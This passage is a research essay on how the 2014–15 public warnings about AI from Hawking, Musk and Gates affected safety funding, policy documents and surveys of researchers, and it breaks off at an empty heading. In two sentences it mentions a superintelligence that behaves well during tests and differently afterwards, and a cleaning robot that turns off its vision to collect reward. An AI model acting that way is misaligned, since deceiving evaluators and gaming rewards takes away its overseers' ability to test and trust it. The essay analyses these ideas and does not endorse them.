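The open letter followed within a week. On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced that more than 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed it. The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wrote of "potential pitfalls" but did not mention extinction. A longer paper attached to the letter covered superintelligence, along with many subjects that were more ordinary.

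Several prominent AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, was one of the first. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, also signed, as did Hawking and Musk. The letter eventually drew more than 8,000 signatures, but that total is poor evidence of what experts thought, because anyone could sign.

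The signatories explained why the research was timely by citing recent progress in AI and the AAAI's 2008–09 panel, the one behind the Asilomar meeting. They cited nothing that Hawking, Musk or Gates had said. This is only weak evidence that the warnings hadn't influenced them, since scientists who wanted a sober letter would have had good reason to leave the celebrities out.

Four days later, on 15 January, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) wrote on FLI's behalf that the experts' agreement had moved Musk to give. She quoted Musk, who said that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and added, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". CSER (2015) reported that the gift followed his participation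 in the conference.

FLI's version suited it, because it would rather have its programme look like a response to scientists than like a billionaire's project. The version is also slightly odd, because it has Musk agreeing with a letter he had signed himself. He had worried about AI since at least June 2014, and four days is very little time to arrange a $10 million programme, so he probably already wanted to do something. The conference gave him researchers to fund and an organisation to pay them. Either way, experts influenced Musk here. His earlier warnings contributed to the gift only if they were the reason FLI invited him.

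### Three hundred applications

*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reports that FLI issued a request for proposals, a public invitation to apply for grants, on 22 January. FLI offered about $6 million for research projects and new centres on AI policy. Researchers sent in about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). That is an average of about $330,000 per application.

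On 1 July, FLI announced that it had chosen 37 projects, about one in eight applications, and planned to give them about $7 million. Musk supplied $6 million of this, which he had restricted to $2 million a year for three years, and Open Philanthropy supplied the rest. FLI reserved the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whatever areas turned out to be most promising.

The grants went both to people already in the field and to newcomers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the largest award was $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy under Bostrom, about a fifth of the total. MIRI also won a grant, but most of the projects were at universities, in groups with no earlier connection to either institute. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions. Dietterich proposed to make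 them recognize situations their designers hadn't foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

The applications show that several hundred teams were willing to openly propose research on keeping AI beneficial. This is some evidence of the subject's standing, because a professor who thought it disreputable would not have applied. The teams also wrote their proposals at short notice, which suggests that they already had relevant skills and ideas.

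But academics routinely apply for grants, and this call was so broad that many could apply without changing their subject. FLI invited proposals on legal liability, privacy, autonomous weapons, the labour market and verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. Alex Aiken, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a grant to build AI software that comes with proofs of its own correctness, useful work that a researcher can do without fearing superintelligence.

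After the first round, FLI told the finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that several applicants then told GiveWell's staff they were considering withdrawing, though those applicants stayed in. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the two rounds. GiveWell never learned why, but suspected that the small budgets had contributed, and that this helped to explain why so few of the winning projects were about deep learning.

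Francesca Rossi, who won a grant and had just joined FLI's scientific advisory board, told FLI that the programme filled a gap in international funding. Her comment suggests that researchers like her already cared about the subject but had lacked a funder.

To separate applicants' interest in the work from the appeal of money, we would need to know how many rejected teams did the work anyway, how many winners continued after their grants ended, or how many teams would have answered the same call in 2013. Even then, we wouldn't know what had prompted that interest. By the time applicants applied, they could have read Hawking's remarks to the BBC, a letter signed by the leaders of their field, and an advertisement for millions of dollars in grants. FLI mentioned Gates, Musk and Hawking when it announced the winners, so it evidently found their names useful for publicity, but that isn't evidence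 that the names attracted applicants.

### What moved Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a better test because it became the largest private source of money for AI safety research and none of the three men controlled it. It began as a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, led the project, and GiveWell published the project's early documents.

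| Date | What Open Philanthropy did | Warnings made by then |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2014 | Began an inquiry into AI risk and interviewed two leading AI researchers | None |
| June 2014 | Karnofsky wrote that he hoped to make AI risk a priority if his current guess proved right | Hawking's April article |
| Between June 2014 and January 2015 | Paused the inquiry to wait for the Puerto Rico conference | Some or all of Hawking's and Musk's |
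| March 2015 | Called the conference "a major update" | All |
| August 2015 | Published its reasons for a $1,186,000 grant to FLI | All |
| 2016 | Made AI risk a major priority for staff time | All |

Karnofsky had known about the subject since 2007, when he met supporters of MIRI. He found their arguments interesting, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he guessed that AI experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI.

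He began to doubt this in 2013, after he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that his friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. They didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

In early 2014, GiveWell's staff tried to find out whether such reasons existed. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) records an interview with the head of Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department. Nine days later the staff spoke to Russell, and the notes from Open Philanthropy (2014) describe "limited serious discussion of potential risks in the AI research community". Dietterich was more reassuring. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*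 (2014) begins its summary of his views by stating that the AI community is concerned about the risks advanced AI could pose to society.

The first two interviews took place before any of the warnings, so the warnings can't have started the inquiry. By June, Karnofsky suspected that people were neglecting the problem without good grounds for confidence, even though action might well help. Hawking's article had appeared by then, but Musk's tweet and Bostrom's book had not.

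Karnofsky was choosing between two explanations of the experts' silence. Call them H, that experts had strong objections they hadn't published, and N, that experts had never examined the question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the effect of a new piece of evidence E:

P(N | E) / P(H | E) = [P(N) / P(H)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | H)].

The last ratio is what matters. Suppose E is the open letter. Hinton, LeCun and Dietterich would have been unlikely to sign if they had strong objections to AI safety research, so the ratio is well above 1 and the letter is evidence for N. If E is instead Hawking's BBC interview, the ratio is close to 1. Hawking was a cosmologist and might never have heard the experts' unpublished objections, so he was about as likely to say what he said whether H or N was true. Someone asking Karnofsky's question should therefore have learned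 almost nothing from the interview.

Open Philanthropy's account from the time mostly fits this reasoning. In a March 2015 post, it wrote that it had sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to the conference and considered the conference "a major update". The main reason it gave was the open letter, which had made it fairly clear that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise thought that AI might carry real risks and that useful research could begin. The post then mentioned Musk's $10 million, but not Hawking, Gates or anything Musk had said.

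Karnofsky's longer account from 2016 better supports the view that the warnings had an effect. He wrote that his "most dramatic" change of mind came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it, and that the conference was another major influence. He said the book had received "a great deal of positive attention, including from public figures". He didn't name the figures, but Musk is the obvious candidate, and Gates had also recommended the book by then.

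Karnofsky's mention of the public figures is the best evidence in the funders' records that the warnings influenced a funder, but it isn't strong. Most of his other points about the reception of Bostrom's book concern AI researchers: Russell agreed that there was a problem, Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. The researchers' reaction surprised him because he had expected them to ignore or attack the book. He was also writing at least a year after the events, and his shorter account in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) doesn't mention the public figures. He gave further reasons unrelated to famous people, such as the excitement about deep learning, improvements at MIRI, and his growing respect for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out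 how to do the most good with limited time and money.

His staff also had doubts about the letter. In its August 2015 report, GiveWell was unsure how far the signatories thought they were endorsing research on losing control of advanced AI. It argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they meant to endorse it, their opinion carried weight, and if they had signed without thinking about it, people who ought to be examining the problem weren't doing so. The argument has some merit, but if both readings lead to the same conclusion, the signatures can't have contributed much to it. By then the staff had looked hard for a good objection and believed that nobody had one.

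If Hawking, Musk and Gates had kept silent, Open Philanthropy would probably have reached the same view at about the same time. It had already begun its inquiry and spoken to Russell, and the book would still have come out and the conference taken place. The enthusiasm of public figures may have made Karnofsky slightly more confident or quicker.

### The first grant and the 2016 decision

Musk's money had a more visible effect on Open Philanthropy than his words did. At first it was a reason to hold back, because Open Philanthropy prefers causes that other funders neglect. In March 2015 it wondered whether his $10 million had made AI safety too crowded. Karnofsky later recalled that the developments that convinced him might have convinced others too, in which case the cause would stop being promising just as he came to believe in it.

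The large number of applications convinced Open Philanthropy to contribute. Lempel read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, and concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and in late June its representatives attended the review panel's final selection meeting. Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

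GiveWell thought FLI would have been very unlikely to fund the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's money, because Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million. Musk had also limited it to $2 million a year, so if FLI chose a project lasting only one or two years, part of the third year's money would be left unspent. Open Philanthropy's money avoided this problem. But GiveWell also thought it fairly likely that some of the successful projects would have found money elsewhere if FLI had turned them down.

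So the grant changed FLI's programme more than it changed research. GiveWell accepted this because it also wanted to build the field of AI safety. It feared that a rejection would discourage talented applicants from ever returning to the subject, and it saw the programme as the first set of grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety. These benefits are plausible but almost impossible to measure.

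GiveWell also disclosed personal and professional ties among the people involved. Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the programme for FLI, was a friend and former colleague of GiveWell's Nick Beckstead. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, now worked for GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy's staff already knew many of the people who worked on AI risk, so they didn't need press coverage to learn about it.

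In September 2015, GiveWell reported that it had raised the priority of AI risk since making the grant. It now thought interest in the field was growing fast enough to justify a full-time specialist. The investigation had taken long enough to slow the search for someone to work on biosecurity, which had been the top priority in March. The following year, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI risk would be a major priority, and that Dewey would work on it full-time while he and Beckstead would both spend significant time on it.

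Karnofsky set out his reasons in another 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would be developed within 20 years. He thought that few people were working on the dangers and that technical research could begin immediately. His team had also approached 35 AI researchers they didn't know well and spoken to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

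In this post, Karnofsky treats publicity mainly as a problem. He complained of exaggerated and inaccurate media portrayals of AI risk, which he feared could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He also listed attention from "some high-profile people" among the reasons to doubt that the cause was neglected, so publicity could also weaken the case for a grant. He went ahead despite the publicity, which makes it hard to argue that it persuaded him.

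### How much the field spent

In February 2017, Sebastian Farquhar estimated total spending in the AI safety field in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He included organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and counted money when researchers spent it rather than when a donor announced it. By his estimate, spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016.

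| Farquhar's estimates (millions of dollars) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's main programme | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, apart from its FLI-funded centre | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Company laboratories (DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI) | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Projects paid for through FLI's grants | 0 | 0.13 | about 2.3 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | about 0.2 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

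Farquhar assumed that the winners of FLI's grants spent nothing in 2015, because universities take months to process money. (The $0.13 million in the table is for Bostrom's new centre, which Farquhar treated separately.) On that assumption, Musk's gift contributed almost nothing to the first doubling. Of the $1.53 million increase, MIRI accounts for $0.70 million and the company laboratories for $0.70 million.

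That still leaves room for the warnings, because MIRI lived on donations and some of its donors may have read about Hawking or Musk. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, but the 2013 figure included one exceptional gift of about $525,000. Without that gift, donations rose by almost half a million dollars in the year when the warnings began. Bostrom's book and MIRI's own fundraising could explain the rise equally well. A list of new donors by month would help, particularly for August 2014, when Musk sent his tweet, and for December, after Hawking's BBC interview. (Many charities receive extra donations in December, so only an unusually large increase would mean much.)

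The grants contributed much more to the second doubling. Farquhar assumed that the winners spent 37 per cent of their $7 million in 2016, or about $2.6 million. Total spending rose by $3.28 million that year, so the grants would account for nearly four-fifths of the rise. The projects he listed individually add up to about $2.3 million, or roughly two-thirds of the rise, because he left out some of the smaller grants and used a lower figure for Bostrom's centre.

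Neither fraction measures the effect of the gift. As GiveWell suspected, some projects would have gone ahead with other money. If d is the share of the work that would have happened anyway, and G is the grant money spent in 2016, then the extra spending is

G × (1 − d).

If G is $2.6 million, a d of one quarter gives $1.95 million, or 59 per cent of the rise, and a d of one half gives $1.3 million, or 40 per cent. Nobody knows what d was. The formula also leaves out any spending that the programme encouraged elsewhere. If a company hired a researcher because FLI's grants had made the subject respectable, the effect would be larger than the formula gives.

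Farquhar's definition of the field also makes some relabelling look like growth. He left out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, but counted them once FLI gave them a grant for AI safety. A computer scientist who had done the same research for ten years would therefore add nothing to the 2014 figure and perhaps $70,000 to the 2016 figure. FLI's broad call encouraged this relabelling.

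The timing may also be wrong. FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015, so some winners probably spent money that autumn, and the grants would then account for part of the first doubling too. The company figures are rougher still. Farquhar guessed how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed each cost $300,000 a year. When a researcher left a non-profit for DeepMind or OpenAI, recorded spending on their work could rise about tenfold even if the work stayed the same. He also included $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, although OpenAI only announced its existence that December.

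Despite these errors, Farquhar's estimates are accurate enough to rule out some explanations. The field spent so little in 2014 that a single gift of $10 million equaled nearly six years of its spending. Since one donor could make that much difference, there is little need to cite public opinion to explain the growth of 2016. Farquhar dated the growth from the publication of *Superintelligence* and credited FLI's grants with starting much of the smaller-scale technical work.

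### Hawking and Gates

Hawking had no comparable fortune, but he supported a new Cambridge centre for studying the future of AI by speaking at its opening in October 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had announced a £10 million grant for the centre in December 2015. It is now called the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its first director was the philosopher Huw Price, who had co-founded CSER with Tallinn and Rees.

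The sum was larger than Musk's gift, though Farquhar counted only a small part of the centre's work as AI safety. Hawking's speech came ten months after the trust announced the money, so it can't have influenced the award, but his earlier warnings might have. The best evidence of whether they did would be the trust's assessment of the application, especially if the reviewers mentioned public concern about AI. Without it, the simplest explanation is that Price and his colleagues, who had been working on such questions since 2012, wrote a good application at a time when AI was advancing quickly.

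Gates didn't pay for FLI's 2015 grants. Kumar names him among the people who had voiced concern, but lists only Musk and Open Philanthropy as sources of the money. Gates may have given to AI safety elsewhere, but probably not on a large scale by 2016. That year, Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky wrote that he knew of no other private funder of AI risk work as large as Musk, and his team had put a lot of effort into listing the field's funders.

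### Musk's own money, and OpenAI

Musk's fear of AI can explain both his warnings and his gift, so the gift doesn't by itself count as an effect of the warnings. But his speech at MIT could have led to his own spending. When he called AI the biggest existential threat, small institutes in the field learned that a very rich man shared their concern. If FLI approached him because of that speech, he might not have given the money had he said nothing in public. Letters between Musk and FLI's founders from the autumn of 2014 could show who approached whom. They might also have met anyway, since he had already invested in AI companies and knew people who worked on the subject.

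The same question applies to OpenAI, on a much larger scale. Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several AI researchers announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2024 Musk sued, alleging that the others had abandoned that purpose. The lawsuit made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

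In that email, concern about AI is an argument for building it. The argument has some force if the technology is coming anyway and a careful developer can make it safer. But a new laboratory also hires researchers, publishes methods and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Only a small part of OpenAI's early work was on safety. At the end of 2016 it employed dozens of people, but AI Impacts estimated that it probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 people working full-time on safety.

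Karnofsky reported that by 2016 Musk was putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI. Open Philanthropy followed in 2017 with $30 million, three times what Musk had given to FLI. The two funders of the first round of academic grants had thus both gone on to support a company-sized effort to build advanced AI, hoping to influence how it was done. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which sped up commercial competition in AI more than any grant slowed it.

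The largest practical result of Musk's fear may well have been more AI development. This does not show that his public warnings had that effect, because he and Altman made their plans in private and would have had the same worries if neither had ever spoken to a journalist. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because without OpenAI many of its researchers would have stayed at Google or joined another laboratory, and someone would eventually have released a popular chatbot, perhaps a year or two later.

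## Government reports and public research budgets

Governments have far more money for research than private donors do. In 2015 the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research related to AI, 110 times what Musk gave to FLI. If the warnings had redirected even a small part of that budget, the effect would have been larger than anything in the private funders' records. The warnings left traces in official documents in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but hardly any in the rules and budgets that followed.

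### From headlines to official documents

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos compiled a chronology of public statements from 2014 to 2018 about AI as an existential threat. He called the speakers "expanding experts" because they were undoubted experts in one subject but were speaking on another. He traced their statements from the press into EU, British and American policy documents, and concluded that the statements had affected those documents while AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he singled out Hawking and Musk as influences on "AI policy discourse" in those years.

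A chronology can show that a document came after a statement and repeated it, which is evidence of citation. To show influence, Galanos would also need evidence that officials did something they would not otherwise have done. Officials who have already chosen a subject often look for a famous quotation to open with, and an official whom Musk alarmed might never mention him.

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes Hawking's April 2014 article in its introduction, including the line that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever". But two paragraphs later, the Members of Parliament (MPs) explained that they had begun the inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when they asked for one. They would have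 had the same complaint without Hawking. Publicity about the warnings may have led them to ask about AI in the first place, but they launched the inquiry in March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's victory, and driverless cars were another obvious reason to ask.

On the same day, 12 October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council wrote that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had highlighted fears of machines escaping human control. It named nobody and gave no reference for the pronouncements, though the description fits Musk and Gates better than Hawking. In a later passage on forecasting AI, however, it cited both the AAAI's 2008–09 panel and the Puerto Rico conference, so the conference influenced the report separately from the warnings.

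The European Parliament offers better evidence because its drafts survive. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015 (European Parliament, *European civil law rules in robotics*). On 31 May 2016 Mady Delvaux, the member in charge, presented the committee's draft resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). She wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control their own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". CNN (2016) quoted the passage in a story mainly about taxing robots.

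The European Parliament removed the draft's reference to human extinction within nine months, whether or not the warnings had put it there. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* records an amendment in which Delvaux herself replaced the timeframe of a few decades with "a long-term perspective" but kept the reference to the survival of the species. The Parliament's final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), states only that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

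It is uncertain whether the warnings influenced Delvaux's passage. The dates fit, but she gave no source for it and could have taken the idea from Bostrom as easily as from Hawking. Such language is easier to trace when a politician repeats a distinctive phrase. In September 2023, for example, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" from a statement that many AI scientists had signed that year (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

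Galanos's finding about absent specialists may hold for newspapers, but it needs qualifying for the British and American reports. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists Stephen Muggleton, who appeared for the AAAI, among the witnesses. The MPs also visited DeepMind and received 67 written submissions, including a joint one from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, FLI and another group. The White House held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. The MPs did give Galanos some support when they attributed the article they quoted to "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", without naming Russell, the AI specialist among its authors.

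### What the officials decided

The American officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. They also thought machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence in all areas within 20 years.

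If this argument is right, the warnings could have been entirely true without giving the government a reason to change course. But the argument depends on whether work on today's systems also prepares people for much more capable ones. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, a workshop speaker, recommended extensive testing as the best way to prevent unintended outcomes. That is sensible for a program that labels photographs, but it might not help with the machine Bostrom worried about, which would be intelligent enough to behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

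The officials relied on specialists when they wrote about safety itself. They quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. The paper illustrates practical problems with a cleaning robot, which might switch off its own vision if it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. Amodei and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt had both helped Open Philanthropy in 2015, so this part of the report owed more to the expert network than to anyone's remarks to the press.

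The officials then recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". They offered no money for this. A companion plan for federal research listed safety among its priorities but did not set agencies' budgets. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) nevertheless called the result "very promising", mainly because the officials had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

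The British MPs thought it too soon for sector-wide regulations. They proposed a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. In evidence to the MPs, the existential-risk institutes had asked for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s, and the innovation foundation Nesta had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission". The institutes' submission is therefore more likely than Hawking's article to have influenced the recommendation.

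The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. In November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that somewhat resembled the MPs' proposal. The centre's first large reviews were about online targeting and biased algorithms.

The European Parliament passed its robotics resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its *Civil law rules on robotics*. It asked the European Commission to propose a directive on civil law, chiefly to settle who is liable when a robot causes harm. The request did not bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU laws.

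Members cut the reference to human survival but strengthened the text in two other places. They added that humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times". They also called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities", where Delvaux had asked in the draft for research programmes with "short-term verification of the outcomes". Counting mentions of extinction would show that the language became less alarming but miss that the requests became more far-sighted.

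The resolution did not lead directly to new funding for AI safety. The Parliament Magazine reported that Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, welcomed the resolution and pointed to SPARC, a robotics partnership that the EU had already set up. The Commission did not propose a general law on AI until April 2021, and the proposal's strictest requirements were for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

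### The National Science Foundation's budget

In 2015, it seemed reasonable to predict either that the warnings might bring government money for safety research or that they might frighten governments away from AI and cause another "AI winter", the term for earlier periods when funding dried up. The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, is useful for checking the second prediction but is a poor test of the first.

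AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* gives yearly figures for the NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems and for the computing directorate it belongs to.

| Fiscal year | Intelligent-systems division ($ million) | All computing ($ million) | Division's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 176.23 | 858.13 | 20.5% |
| 2014 | 184.87 | 892.60 | 20.7% |
| 2015 | 194.58 | 932.98 | 20.9% |
| 2016 (estimate) | 194.90 | 935.82 | 20.8% |
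| 2017 (request) | 207.20 | 994.80 | 20.8% |

The division's share stayed at about a fifth throughout. In 2016 its budget grew by only 0.2 per cent, but the rest of the computing budget grew by only 0.3 per cent, so the division's slow growth does not by itself suggest a loss of confidence in AI.

A simple calculation compares the division with the rest of computing, which the warnings gave nobody a reason to fear. Write D for the division's budget and R for the rest of the directorate's. If the division had grown at the same rate as everything else, its 2016 budget would have been D₂₀₁₄ × (R₂₀₁₆ / R₂₀₁₄), so the difference to explain is

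D₂₀₁₆ − D₂₀₁₄ × (R₂₀₁₆ / R₂₀₁₄) = 194.90 − 184.87 × (740.92 / 707.73) ≈ 1.4.

The division received about $1.4 million more than this, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. The requested figures for 2017 give almost the same result, $1.5 million. Neither difference is large enough to need an explanation. Progress in deep learning might also have raised the division's budget while fear lowered it.

Timing weakens the test further, because American budgets take a long time to prepare. The White House sent Congress its fiscal 2015 request in March 2014, a month before Hawking's article, and its 2016 request within a week of Gates's answer on Reddit. Congress could still have changed those requests, but the 2017 request was the first that officials drew up after all the warnings. They asked for a 6 per cent increase for the division.

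Other evidence also counts against the prediction that governments would become afraid of AI. They were evidently more worried about falling behind in it. Federal spending on unclassified AI research in the United States rose from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. In July 2016 Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". In Britain, the main public funder of engineering research had tripled its spending on robotics since 2010, to £33.8 million. South Korea announced in March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI by 2020.

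The prediction that safety research would gain is much harder to check with these totals. Farquhar estimates that the whole AI safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014, which was less than 1 per cent of the division's budget that year. The NSF could have doubled the field's spending without visibly changing any number in the table. Also, only one of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence, is mainly about AI. The others cover data management and how people interact with computers. To find safety research, someone would have to sort the individual grants from before and after 2014 by subject.

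### The first public money for safety

Whether governments paid for AI safety research before 2020 depends on how broadly one defines it. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI, meant to help users understand and trust a system's decisions. A year later it announced Assured Autonomy, meant to keep checking that vehicles and other machines remain safe as they learn. FLI had paid Veloso and Aiken for similar work on explanation and verification in 2015, so a definition that includes those grants should include DARPA's programmes too. But the military has its own reasons for wanting reliable machines, and neither programme was about losing control of a superintelligence.

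In 2020, Britain's public research funders began a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, again mostly about making machines such as vehicles and robots dependable. Larger sums for the safety of the most advanced AI came in 2023. In April the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The government wanted Britain to have its own expertise in the technology, and it wanted people to be able to use these systems safely. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose stated mission was to keep rapid advances in AI from taking the country by surprise.

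In the United States, the NSF invited proposals in early 2023 for a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The agency argued that safety was becoming more important as AI systems grew, gained new abilities and were used where mistakes could have serious consequences. Such programmes take months to prepare, so planning probably began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Open Philanthropy, a private funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk, helped pay for the programme, and so was a more direct cause of it than anything Hawking, Musk or Gates had said eight years earlier.

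## Surveys and publication counts of AI researchers

If the warnings influenced AI researchers, surveys should show more concern after 2014 than before, and the number of safety papers, workshops and organisations should have started growing faster soon afterwards. Support for safety research rose from about half of machine-learning researchers in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. But researchers first answered that question more than a year after the warnings, so there is no earlier figure to compare these with.

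### Opinion before and after the warnings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists nine earlier surveys of AI experts, from 2009 to 2019. None took place between May 2013 and May 2016, the period when surveys would be most useful for this question.

The last survey before the gap is reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. From November 2012 to May 2013, they emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 responses (31 per cent). The recipients came from a conference on the philosophy of AI (43 of 88 replied), two Oxford conferences on human-level AI (72 of 111), the Greek AI association (26 of about 250) and a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors (29 of 100). The largest group of respondents, from the Oxford conferences, already took human-level AI seriously enough to attend a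 meeting about it. Some sceptics refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to imagine machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, then to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They did not ask whether society should do more safety research, so there is no figure on that question from before the warnings.

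In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put nearly the same question to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied. Their closest match in the earlier survey is the most-cited group, who also worked mainly on technical AI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the question.

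| Average probability of each long-run effect | Most-cited AI authors, May 2013 | Conference authors, 2016 | Conference authors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 40% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 9% | 14% |

A year before the first warning, survey respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8 per cent. About 16 months after the last warning, the average was 9 per cent. The surveys defined the machines differently, which makes the small rise more surprising. Respondents in 2016 imagined machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines should make catastrophe seem more likely than the ones in the earlier survey, which only matched a typical worker.

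This comparison could still hide a real change, because the 2013 figure comes from only 29 people. In later surveys, individual answers to questions about extinction had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If the 29 varied as much, the margin of error for their average is

1.96 × 22 / √29 ≈ 8 points.

So the true average in 2013 could have been close to zero or as high as 16 per cent. The most-cited authors were also older than the average academic, and older researchers may think differently from the people who write most conference papers. The comparison makes a very large change in opinion unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

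Some AI researchers had worried long before 2014 that intelligent machines might take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual takeover, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

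### Support for more safety research

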